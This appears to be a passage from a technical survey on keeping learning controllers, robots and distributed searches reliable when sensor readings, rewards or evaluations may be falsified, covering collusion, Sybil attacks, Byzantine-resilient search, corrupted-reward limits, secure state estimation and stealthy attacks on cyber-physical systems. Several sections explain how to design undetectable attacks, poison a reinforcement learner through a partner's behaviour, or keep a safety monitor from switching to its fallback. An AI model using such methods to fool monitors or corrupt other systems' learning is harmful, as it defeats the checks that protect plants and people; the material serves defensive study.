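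Repeating tasks is expensive even in ordinary distributed computing. Szajda points out that giving the same task to several participants uses up processor time, the basic resource of firms that sell such services.

Random checks take less computation if the aim is only to detect widespread falsification. Krings (2005) describes algorithms that recompute randomly chosen tasks and then certify, with a known chance of error, that nobody has massively attacked the computation. If at least a tenth of the results are false, 44 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding one, however many results there are. But a (1+1) algorithm that never re-evaluates its incumbent can fail because of one false score. In a search with 30,000 evaluations, 44 random checks would have about a 0.15 per cent chance of including that score.

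### Errors that occur together

These calculations assume that errors are independent, so one false report about a candidate does not make another more likely. A faulty sensor breaks this assumption when every trial uses it. If the sensor misjudges the same fifth of controllers in every trial, a majority vote will be wrong about that fifth whether it counts five trials or 500.

Repeating trials also helps less when their errors are partly dependent. Suppose a shared fault gives wrong results for the same 10 per cent of candidates in every trial, and independent errors raise each trial's total error rate to 20 per cent. A majority vote over five trials is then wrong 11 per cent of the time, and more trials can't reduce this below 10 per cent.

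Dishonest participants can create dependence deliberately, and Staab calls collusion the main threat to methods that rely on redundancy. If colluding hosts tell each other which tasks they hold, they can choose to lie only when they have a majority of a task's copies. Under a scheme like MilkyWay@Home's, the server would then record an error against each honest host in the minority and check it more often, while the colluders' error rates fell.

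One person can also run many hosts. Xu (2012) treats such Sybil attacks as a threat alongside false results. If an attacker controls 60 per cent of a large pool and always lies, repeating evaluations makes a wrong result more likely. A single randomly assigned evaluation is false 60 per cent of the time, while a majority of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time.

Besides replication, Xu lists quizzes as a basis for defences. A quiz is a task whose answer the server already knows, mixed in with the real tasks. It can expose colluders even if they all give the same answer, provided they can't recognise it. A robot could similarly retest a controller whose score is well established. If that controller suddenly scored much higher or lower, the program should stop replacing the incumbent until someone had checked whether the sensors, the scoring or the surroundings had changed.

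### Averages and medians

Majority voting needs honest reports to match. When they vary slightly, the program can combine them with an average or a median instead.

These behave differently under Cotta's inverter. In the earlier example, it turned a score of 89 into 36 and a score of 40 into 85, and it would turn 88 into 37. The table gives the chance that the candidate worth 89 beats each rival if each report is independently inverted with probability 0.2.

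| Scoring rule | Against a rival worth 88 | Against a rival worth 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One evaluation each | 80% | 80% |
| Average of five | 66% | 98% |
| Median of five | 94% | 94% |

Averaging works best when the candidates' true scores are far apart, because it takes several inverted reports to close the gap. When the scores are close, averaging does worse than a single evaluation. One inverted report lowers the better candidate's average by 10.6 points, while its true lead is 1 point, so the result mostly depends on which candidate had fewer inverted reports. Up to two false reports out of five do not change the median.

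Comparisons between candidates tend to become closer as evolution progresses, which favours using the median. The median is also safer when an attacker can report any number. One false report of 1,000 among five would raise a candidate's average by nearly 200, but it could not push the median above the highest honest score.

### Letting every participant repeat the evaluation

The server is a weak point if someone can tamper with its decisions. *Trustless parallel local search for effective distributed algorithm discovery* (Besarabov and Kolev, 2020) addresses this with a blockchain that lets anonymous computers take part in a search and makes their performance evaluations publicly verifiable.

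Kucharavy, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients*, combined a simple evolutionary search with established methods for reaching agreement among computers that do not trust one another. Their version for a closed group works like this:

1. All workers start from the same parameters and try random changes. A random seed of less than 16 bytes determines each change.
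2. A worker that finds an improvement broadcasts the seed. The broadcast protocol delivers messages to all honest workers in the same order.
3. Every worker reconstructs the change from the seed and evaluates it.
4. If the improvement is real, the honest workers adopt it and continue from the new parameters. If not, they reject it and can ban the sender.

Each worker relies on its own evaluation, so an inflated score has no effect. Sending the seed also keeps messages short, even for a model with billions of parameters.

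Checking adds proportionally less work when improvements are rare. With 100 workers, each proposal takes about 100 evaluations to check. If the group needs 10,000 attempts to find an improvement, checking adds about 1 per cent to the work. If it needs only 50, checking takes twice as much work as searching. Dishonest workers could also waste the group's time with worthless proposals, which is a good reason to use the optional ban.

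The group adopts the first valid improvement it receives, which may not be the best available. Kucharavy and colleagues bound the chance that a better one turns up during the broadcast by

(broadcast time × number of workers) / (attempts per improvement × time per evaluation).

For 100 workers, a broadcast time of 0.1 seconds, one-second evaluations and 10,000 attempts per improvement, this is 0.1 per cent.

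They also designed an open version that anyone can join. It uses proof of work, the method by which computers compete to add the next block to Bitcoin's blockchain, but the competition includes evaluating candidates. Honest participants must have sufficiently more computing power than dishonest ones. The study contains proofs and pseudocode for both versions but no experiments.

Both versions assume that every worker has all the training data and that the same parameters always produce the same score. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that runs on stored data, but not for a robot.

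### Paying to verify a few rewards

A bandit learner can sometimes use extra resources to get a reliable measurement. For example, a network controller could query a trusted computer at the far end to find out how quickly a burst of data arrived. Rangi, Xu and colleagues' 2021 bandit study assumes that such a check always reveals the true reward, and examines how many checks a learner needs.

They proved that, over T rounds, a number of checks proportional to log T is enough to keep the learner's regret growing only with log T, as it would without an attack, however much the attacker changes the unchecked rewards. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee this with fewer checks, apart from a constant factor.

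A simple version for the two network routes, where A's average reward is 0.3 higher than B's, shows why so few are needed. The controller tries each route n times, verifies every reward, and then always uses the route with the higher average. A standard inequality limits the chance of picking the wrong route to exp(−0.3²n). Setting this equal to 1/T gives

n = ln T / 0.3².

For a million rounds, the controller needs 154 checks per route, or 308 in total. It loses about 46 in reward while trying B, compared with about 300,000 under the attack that falsified A's rewards. For ten million rounds, it would need only about 50 more checks in total.

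This version requires the designer to know roughly how large the gap is. If the gap were 0.03, the controller would need a hundred times as many checks. Rangi and colleagues also describe Secure-UCB, which works like an ordinary UCB learner but verifies rewards as it runs.

The simple version resists attack because it ignores every reward after the first 308, so it would also miss a real change, such as route A becoming congested. A controller that has to keep adapting must keep running checks, and the number it needs depends on how often the routes change as well as on the number of rounds.

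If the learner has a fixed budget of B checks, the guarantee is weaker. Rangi and colleagues' algorithm for this case limits regret to the order of

min(C, T/√B),

where C is the attacker's total change to the rewards. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the second term is 10,000, even if C is 100,000. Halving it would take four times as many checks. The guarantee covers only attackers who choose their changes before seeing which option the learner picks.

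### Why a robot cannot repeat a trial exactly

Computers can repeat an evaluation exactly only if the designers arrange for it. In the MilkyWay@Home simulations, a random seed sets the stars' starting positions. Desell and colleagues report that the best parameters from one search gave fitness values from −30 to −1,200 with different seeds. Two honest hosts with different seeds would therefore appear to contradict each other. The project also used a special mathematics library so that different kinds of computer would give the same results.

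A trial on a physical robot cannot be repeated exactly, as a simulation can by reusing its random seed. Montanier and Bredeche's robot started each trial wherever the previous one ended, with less battery charge each time. The same controller will therefore get different scores even without tampering, so a check has to allow for some disagreement, and an attacker can alter scores within that allowance without being detected.

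If single scores for the same controller vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a check that compares two scores and accepts 95 per cent of untampered pairs has to allow a difference of 0.28. It would usually accept a score that someone had raised by 0.1, which is enough to decide many comparisons between controllers. Comparing two averages of 25 trials each reduces the allowance to about 0.055, but the 50 trials, at 14 seconds each, take nearly 12 minutes. A robot could make only six such checks in the 70 minutes that Montanier and Bredeche's experiment lasted.

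Gradual changes can also bias the comparison. Suppose a draining battery lowers the score by a further 0.002 with each trial. If the robot runs the incumbent 25 times and then the challenger 25 times, the challenger's average will be 0.05 too low relative to the incumbent's. Alternating between them reduces the difference to 0.002. But an attacker could predict which trials to falsify if the alternation were fixed, so a random order within each pair is safer. The random order protects against this only if the attacker can't recognise the controllers by how they drive.

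Repeated trials with the robot's own sensors would still reproduce any constant fault. A camera above the corridor could measure speed and distance from the walls independently. If it checked only one trial in ten, most scores would remain unverified, but the program could save the checks for challengers about to replace the incumbent and for re-evaluations in which the incumbent's score drops sharply.

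## What input validation cannot establish

A camera above the corridor is useful because it supplies information that the robot's own sensors don't. Without extra information of that kind, no test can expose certain manipulations, however well engineers design it. The reason is a short argument:

1. A validator's verdict depends only on the data it receives and the assumptions its designer built into it.
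2. An honest world and a manipulated world can both fit those assumptions and produce the same data.
3. The validator then gives the same verdict in both worlds.
4. The two worlds call for different controllers.

If two situations give the learner the same data but need different controllers, it ends up with the wrong controller in at least one of them. For example, when a pump's best speed seems to have moved from 5 to 7, the pump should run at 7 if wear caused the change and at 5 if an attacker faked it.

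### Testing the premises

The data include everything the validator can use, such as timestamps, signatures and the plant's responses to test signals. A better algorithm or a faster computer does not add to these data. With another sensor, the validator may be able to distinguish two worlds that looked alike before, but the same argument applies to the larger set of data.

A validator could choose its verdict at random, but the odds would be the same whether the data were honest or faked. If it accepts the pump's measurements 70 per cent of the time, it rejects honest data 30 per cent of the time and accepts faked data 70 per cent of the time. These two error rates always add up to 100 per cent, so at least one is 50 per cent or more.

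The same controller is sometimes best in both worlds. For instance, a constant sensor error does not change the pump's best speed. When the best controllers differ, a compromise such as a speed of 6 can sometimes limit the loss.

The premise that two such worlds exist is the hardest to settle, because it depends on what the attacker can reach and which assumptions the designer can justify. If an attacker can alter only one of three thermometers, there may be no manipulated world that matches the honest one. Researchers have worked out exactly when such worlds exist for several kinds of system.

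The argument also doesn't make wear and attack equally likely. An engineer who has seen a thousand worn pumps and no attacks can reasonably judge wear more likely. But that confidence comes from the earlier pumps, not from the measurements being tested, and an attacker can exploit it.

### No free lunch with corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues proved a version of the argument for reinforcement learning. In their example, a household robot can spend its time in the shower or baking in the kitchen. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and two explanations fit these observations.

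| | Shower | Kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if the sensor is accurate | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if the sensor inverts everything | 0 | 1 |

A robot that spends a share p of its time in the shower loses 1 − p per step if the sensor is accurate and p per step if it is inverted. Always choosing the shower risks losing 1 per step. The safest choice is to spend half the time there, which loses 0.5 per step in either case.

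The general proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward in a state is R, the true reward in the mirror world is 1 − R, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards across the two add up to 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues concluded that if any rewards and any corruption are possible, no learner's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst learner.

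If rewards can be corrupted in any way at all, observed rewards carry no information about true ones. Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself to solve this. Suppose a robot can move freely among ten states, whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it knows that at most two are corrupt. An ordinary learner settles in the state with the observed reward of 1. But the true reward there may be 0.1, while the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The robot then gets 0.9 less per step than it could, for ever. Everitt and colleagues showed that a learner that allows for corruption and tries to maximise true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

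The robot can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check a corrupt reward against. Suppose there are two states, A and B, at most one is corrupt, and the robot observes a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If the robot could also learn about each state while in the other, for example from a human's evaluation, and got the same answers in both, the true rewards would have to be 0 in A and 1 in B, because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

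If a robot observed different rewards for the same state from two places, it could not tell which place was corrupt. To guarantee that it can learn every true reward, it must be able to observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. This assumes that errors depend on where the robot is, not on what it is assessing. A Khepera robot that scored the same controller in several rooms could detect an infrared lamp distorting the scores in one of them, but it could not detect a worn sensor this way because the sensor would affect the scores in every room.

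### How many false sensors can be outvoted

The same factor of two limits how many false sensors a system can tolerate. Suppose three thermometers in a tank read 20, 20 and 30 degrees. If at most one is false, the temperature is 20. If two may be false, the temperature could also be 30, because both thermometers reading 20 could be false.

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) found how many false sensors a program can tolerate when it works out the state of a linear plant, which may take several sensors and several readings. A program can recover the state despite q false sensors if and only if any two different states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

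An example with four thermometers (q = 2) shows why 2q sensors are too few. If the tank is at 20 degrees and an attacker sets two of them to 30, the readings are 20, 20, 30 and 30. The readings would be the same if the tank were at 30 and the attacker had set the other two to 20. The attacker has to falsify only half of the sensors that could distinguish the two temperatures.

The number of false sensors must therefore be less than half the total. A system with three or four sensors can tolerate at most one false sensor, and a system with five or six can tolerate at most two. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) found the same maximum when the attacker can switch between sensors over time. Engineers often restate Fawzi and colleagues' condition as a requirement that the state remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed.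 *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) still gives this as the limit for a fixed set of attacked sensors.

Counting sensors can be misleading, because some may not measure the quantity in question. For example, a cart on a track might have one position sensor and four speed sensors. If the cart starts 3 metres further along, all four speed sensors read the same. Only the position sensor shows the difference, so the system cannot tolerate even one false sensor.

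Fawzi and colleagues showed that a local controller can help by changing how the plant behaves. If it makes the cart's speed depend on its position in a known way, the position can also be calculated from the speed readings, and the system can tolerate two false sensors. But the local controller must receive genuine readings, for example over a protected cable.

The requirement can also be weaker if the full state does not matter. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studied systems in which a monitor switches from a learned controller to a verified fallback when the plant nears an unsafe state. The monitor needs only enough information to decide whether the plant is safe. If the cart's only danger is excessive speed, the system can tolerate two false sensors even without the local controller, because the monitor does not need the cart's position.

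Al-Eryani proved that this weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for safety if the measurements contain no noise and the learned controller can drive the plant into the states that the sensors fail to reveal. In a simulated mobile network with six cells and eight measurement channels, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel if the load in every cell mattered, two if only one cell's load mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

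Liu (2025) argues in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* that a program can sometimes recover the state even if half or more of the sensors give false readings. The method calculates a candidate state for each possible set of attacked sensors, and one candidate must be correct. In an example with three sensors, two of which gave false readings, the candidates for the first part of the state were 1, 4 and 3. The true value was 1, but it cannot be identified from those three numbers alone.

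Liu therefore requires more redundancy and looks for a candidate value that appears repeatedly. This fails if the attacker makes the false candidates match too, which Liu considers very hard because the attacker must know and solve the plant's equations. With four thermometers in one tank, however, the attacker only has to set two of them to the same temperature. Liu's method exceeds the usual limit by assuming that attackers coordinate poorly, so it does not contradict Fawzi and colleagues.

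### Attacks that leave no trace

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that an attack that is stealthy against one detector, such as CUSUM, may still be caught by a different type. An attack is undetectable if no detector with the same information could catch it.

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) analyses these attacks on linear plants, assuming the attacker knows the plant's equations and state. An attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same outputs in normal operation, perhaps from a different starting state.

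Detectors that check each moment's readings separately are the easiest to fool. Suppose the state of a power grid is a single number θ, and two meters measure θ and 2θ. If θ is 3, they read 3 and 6. An attacker who adds 1 and 2 changes the readings to 4 and 8, exactly what the meters would show if θ were 4. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the general rule for a simplified grid model. If the true measurements are Hθ, where H is a matrix, adding Hc shifts the estimated state by c without creating a suspicious residual.

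A detector that follows the plant over time is harder to evade, because false data must fit the plant's dynamics at every moment. Attackers can produce such data if they control the right inputs and sensors. For example, a thief who drains 2 litres a minute from a tank can add 2 litres a minute back to the level reading, so that it matches the reading from an untouched tank. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an undetectable theft from a reservoir in a model water network.

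Some attacks are undetectable even though every sensor reading is accurate. Let y be a measured deviation in one part of a plant and h an unmeasured deviation in another, and suppose that

y⁺ = 0.5y + h − a

h⁺ = 0.5h + a,

where a is what an attacker adds through a hijacked actuator. Without an attack, both deviations die out. If y starts at zero and the attacker always sets a equal to h, the two terms cancel in the first equation and y stays at zero. But h now grows by 50 per cent per step. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 33 after 20 steps, while the sensor accurately reports zero, just as it would if the whole plant were at rest. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an undetectable attack exists exactly when the attacker's inputs can produce hidden motion of this kind.

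They also proved that a secret test signal cannot reveal these attacks. In a linear plant, the effects of the attack and the test signal add up. An attack with no effect on the output still has none when engineers add the signal, so the attacker doesn't need to know the signal. Secret signals do catch cruder attacks, such as replays of old recordings.

An attacker may not need the plant's equations to design an undetectable attack. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) shows how to characterise perfectly undetectable attacks from sufficiently varied recordings of a plant's inputs and outputs. Defenders can use the same calculation to find which components are most exposed. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which false sensor data can hide the effect of false commands, and proposes a coding scheme to prevent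 this. The scheme presumably fails if the attacker learns the code or falsifies the signal before it is encoded.

### A signed reading can be false

A digital signature proves which device sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true. Cars in North America can sign the safety messages they broadcast to other vehicles, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Security factsheet* lists confidence in a message's source among the benefits. But as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out, a car with valid credentials and tampered sensors can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic check.

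An attacker may also falsify a reading before it can be signed. In *Trick or Heat?*, radio interference acted on the amplifier inside the temperature sensor's circuit, before the voltage was converted into digital data. A chip that signed each reading would have signed the false temperature. Someone could get a similar result by pointing a hair dryer at the thermometer, which would correctly measure the temperature of the air around it but not the temperature of the room.

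Signatures are still useful because they limit how an attacker can get in. If every thermometer signs its readings, an intruder on the network can't rewrite them all at once and has to tamper with each thermometer or steal its key. It is then more reasonable to assume that most readings are genuine.

### True readings from arranged conditions

A controller can learn the wrong thing even if every reading is true and every sensor is exposed to the conditions it is meant to measure. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only how the learner's partner behaves during training.

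In the simplest example, a learner's partner chooses action a or b. The learner earns 1 for matching the partner's choice, 0 for not matching it, and a fixed reward r for doing nothing. The partner normally always chooses a, so the learner should too. Suppose r is 0.6 and an attacker makes the partner choose at random. Matching then earns 0.5 on average, and the learner correctly learns that doing nothing is better. When the partner goes back to always choosing a, the learner keeps doing nothing and earns 0.6 when it could earn 1.

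If the partner really were unpredictable, the learner would receive the same data and doing nothing would be right. The two cases differ only in what the partner does after training, so even perfect sensors could not distinguish them during training. A learner that kept learning and still tried action a from time to time would eventually correct the mistake, but it would lose reward in the meantime.

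If r were below 0.5, this attacker could not make doing nothing the best choice, whatever the partner did. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether an attacker can force a chosen policy in this way is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) also found that manipulating how an environment responds, for example by changing supply and demand in a stock-control problem, is harder than manipulating rewards and may not always work.

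Safety monitors handle conditions staged by an attacker better than learning controllers do. Al-Eryani describes an attacker whose phones create real congestion in a mobile network and report it accurately. A safety monitor can respond correctly because it needs only an accurate measurement of the present load. A controller that learns from the same reports also needs them to be typical of future conditions, which no measurement of the present can guarantee.

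### What each defence assumes

Defences add data or assumptions that rule out some possible manipulations. A trusted reference sensor adds data that the attacker cannot alter. In Al-Eryani's network, phones supplied six measurement channels and counters inside the base stations supplied the rest. With three counters that no attacker could influence, the system could tolerate corruption in all six phone channels instead of two, because those counters were enough to determine the state. This defence works only if nobody can in fact influence the reference and the reference measures what matters.

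A few trusted records can do a similar job for stored data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers datasets in which most records may be false. From such data, a learner can often produce a short list of possible answers, at least one close to the truth, and use the trusted records to choose among them. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how to make the listed answers more accurate, which would also improve the final choice.

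A validator can use physical limits to reject impossible changes. If wear can move the pump's best speed by at most 0.1 a day, the validator can reject a jump from 5 to 7 overnight. But an attacker who fakes a change of 0.1 a day will still reach 7 in 20 days. The limit also has to allow for every real change, and a broken blade might move the best speed much faster than wear does.

Independent sources that score the same state can outvote false ones, but, as with repeated trials, only if their errors have no common cause.

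Secret probing assumes that the attacker cannot respond correctly to the probe. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) applies it to active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. If a Khepera briefly switched off its infrared emitter at a random moment, it could detect an infrared lamp imitating a wall, because the lamp would keep shining. A piece of cardboard that someone placed in front of the robot would pass the test, because it reflects the robot's infrared light.

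The most common assumption in the theory is that the number of corrupt inputs is limited. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, gives the learner an upper limit on how many labels an attacker may flip. Algorithms whose loss grows with total corruption likewise protect a learner only if that total is small.

The data often cannot confirm such a limit. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a learner that copies an expert from corrupted demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations go left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. The expert may always go left, with a fifth of the demonstrations corrupted, or may go right a fifth of the time, with no corruption. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs other information, such as who had access to the recordings.

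The limit on how many false sensors a controller can tolerate also depends on an accurate model of the plant. Al-Eryani found that an error of a fraction of a per cent in a model estimated from data could change the calculated number of tolerable corrupt channels by a factor of three. If an adaptive controller estimates its model from the same readings it is testing, an attacker who falsifies those readings may also have poisoned the model.

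If no justified assumption can distinguish between the possible worlds that fit the same inputs, a controller can still choose an action that is safe in all of them. Al-Eryani simulated an attack in which the readings fitted both a safe state and an unsafe one. A monitor that accepted the state the attacker favoured never switched to the fallback, and the plant reached 53 times its safe limit. A monitor that switched as soon as any state consistent with the readings came too close to the limit kept the plant at 58 per cent of the limit. But an attacker could still make this monitor switch to the fallback at will.

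A learner could require a new controller to outperform the current one in every possible state of the world consistent with the data before adopting it. An attacker could then stop the learning by keeping the data so ambiguous that no new controller meets this requirement.
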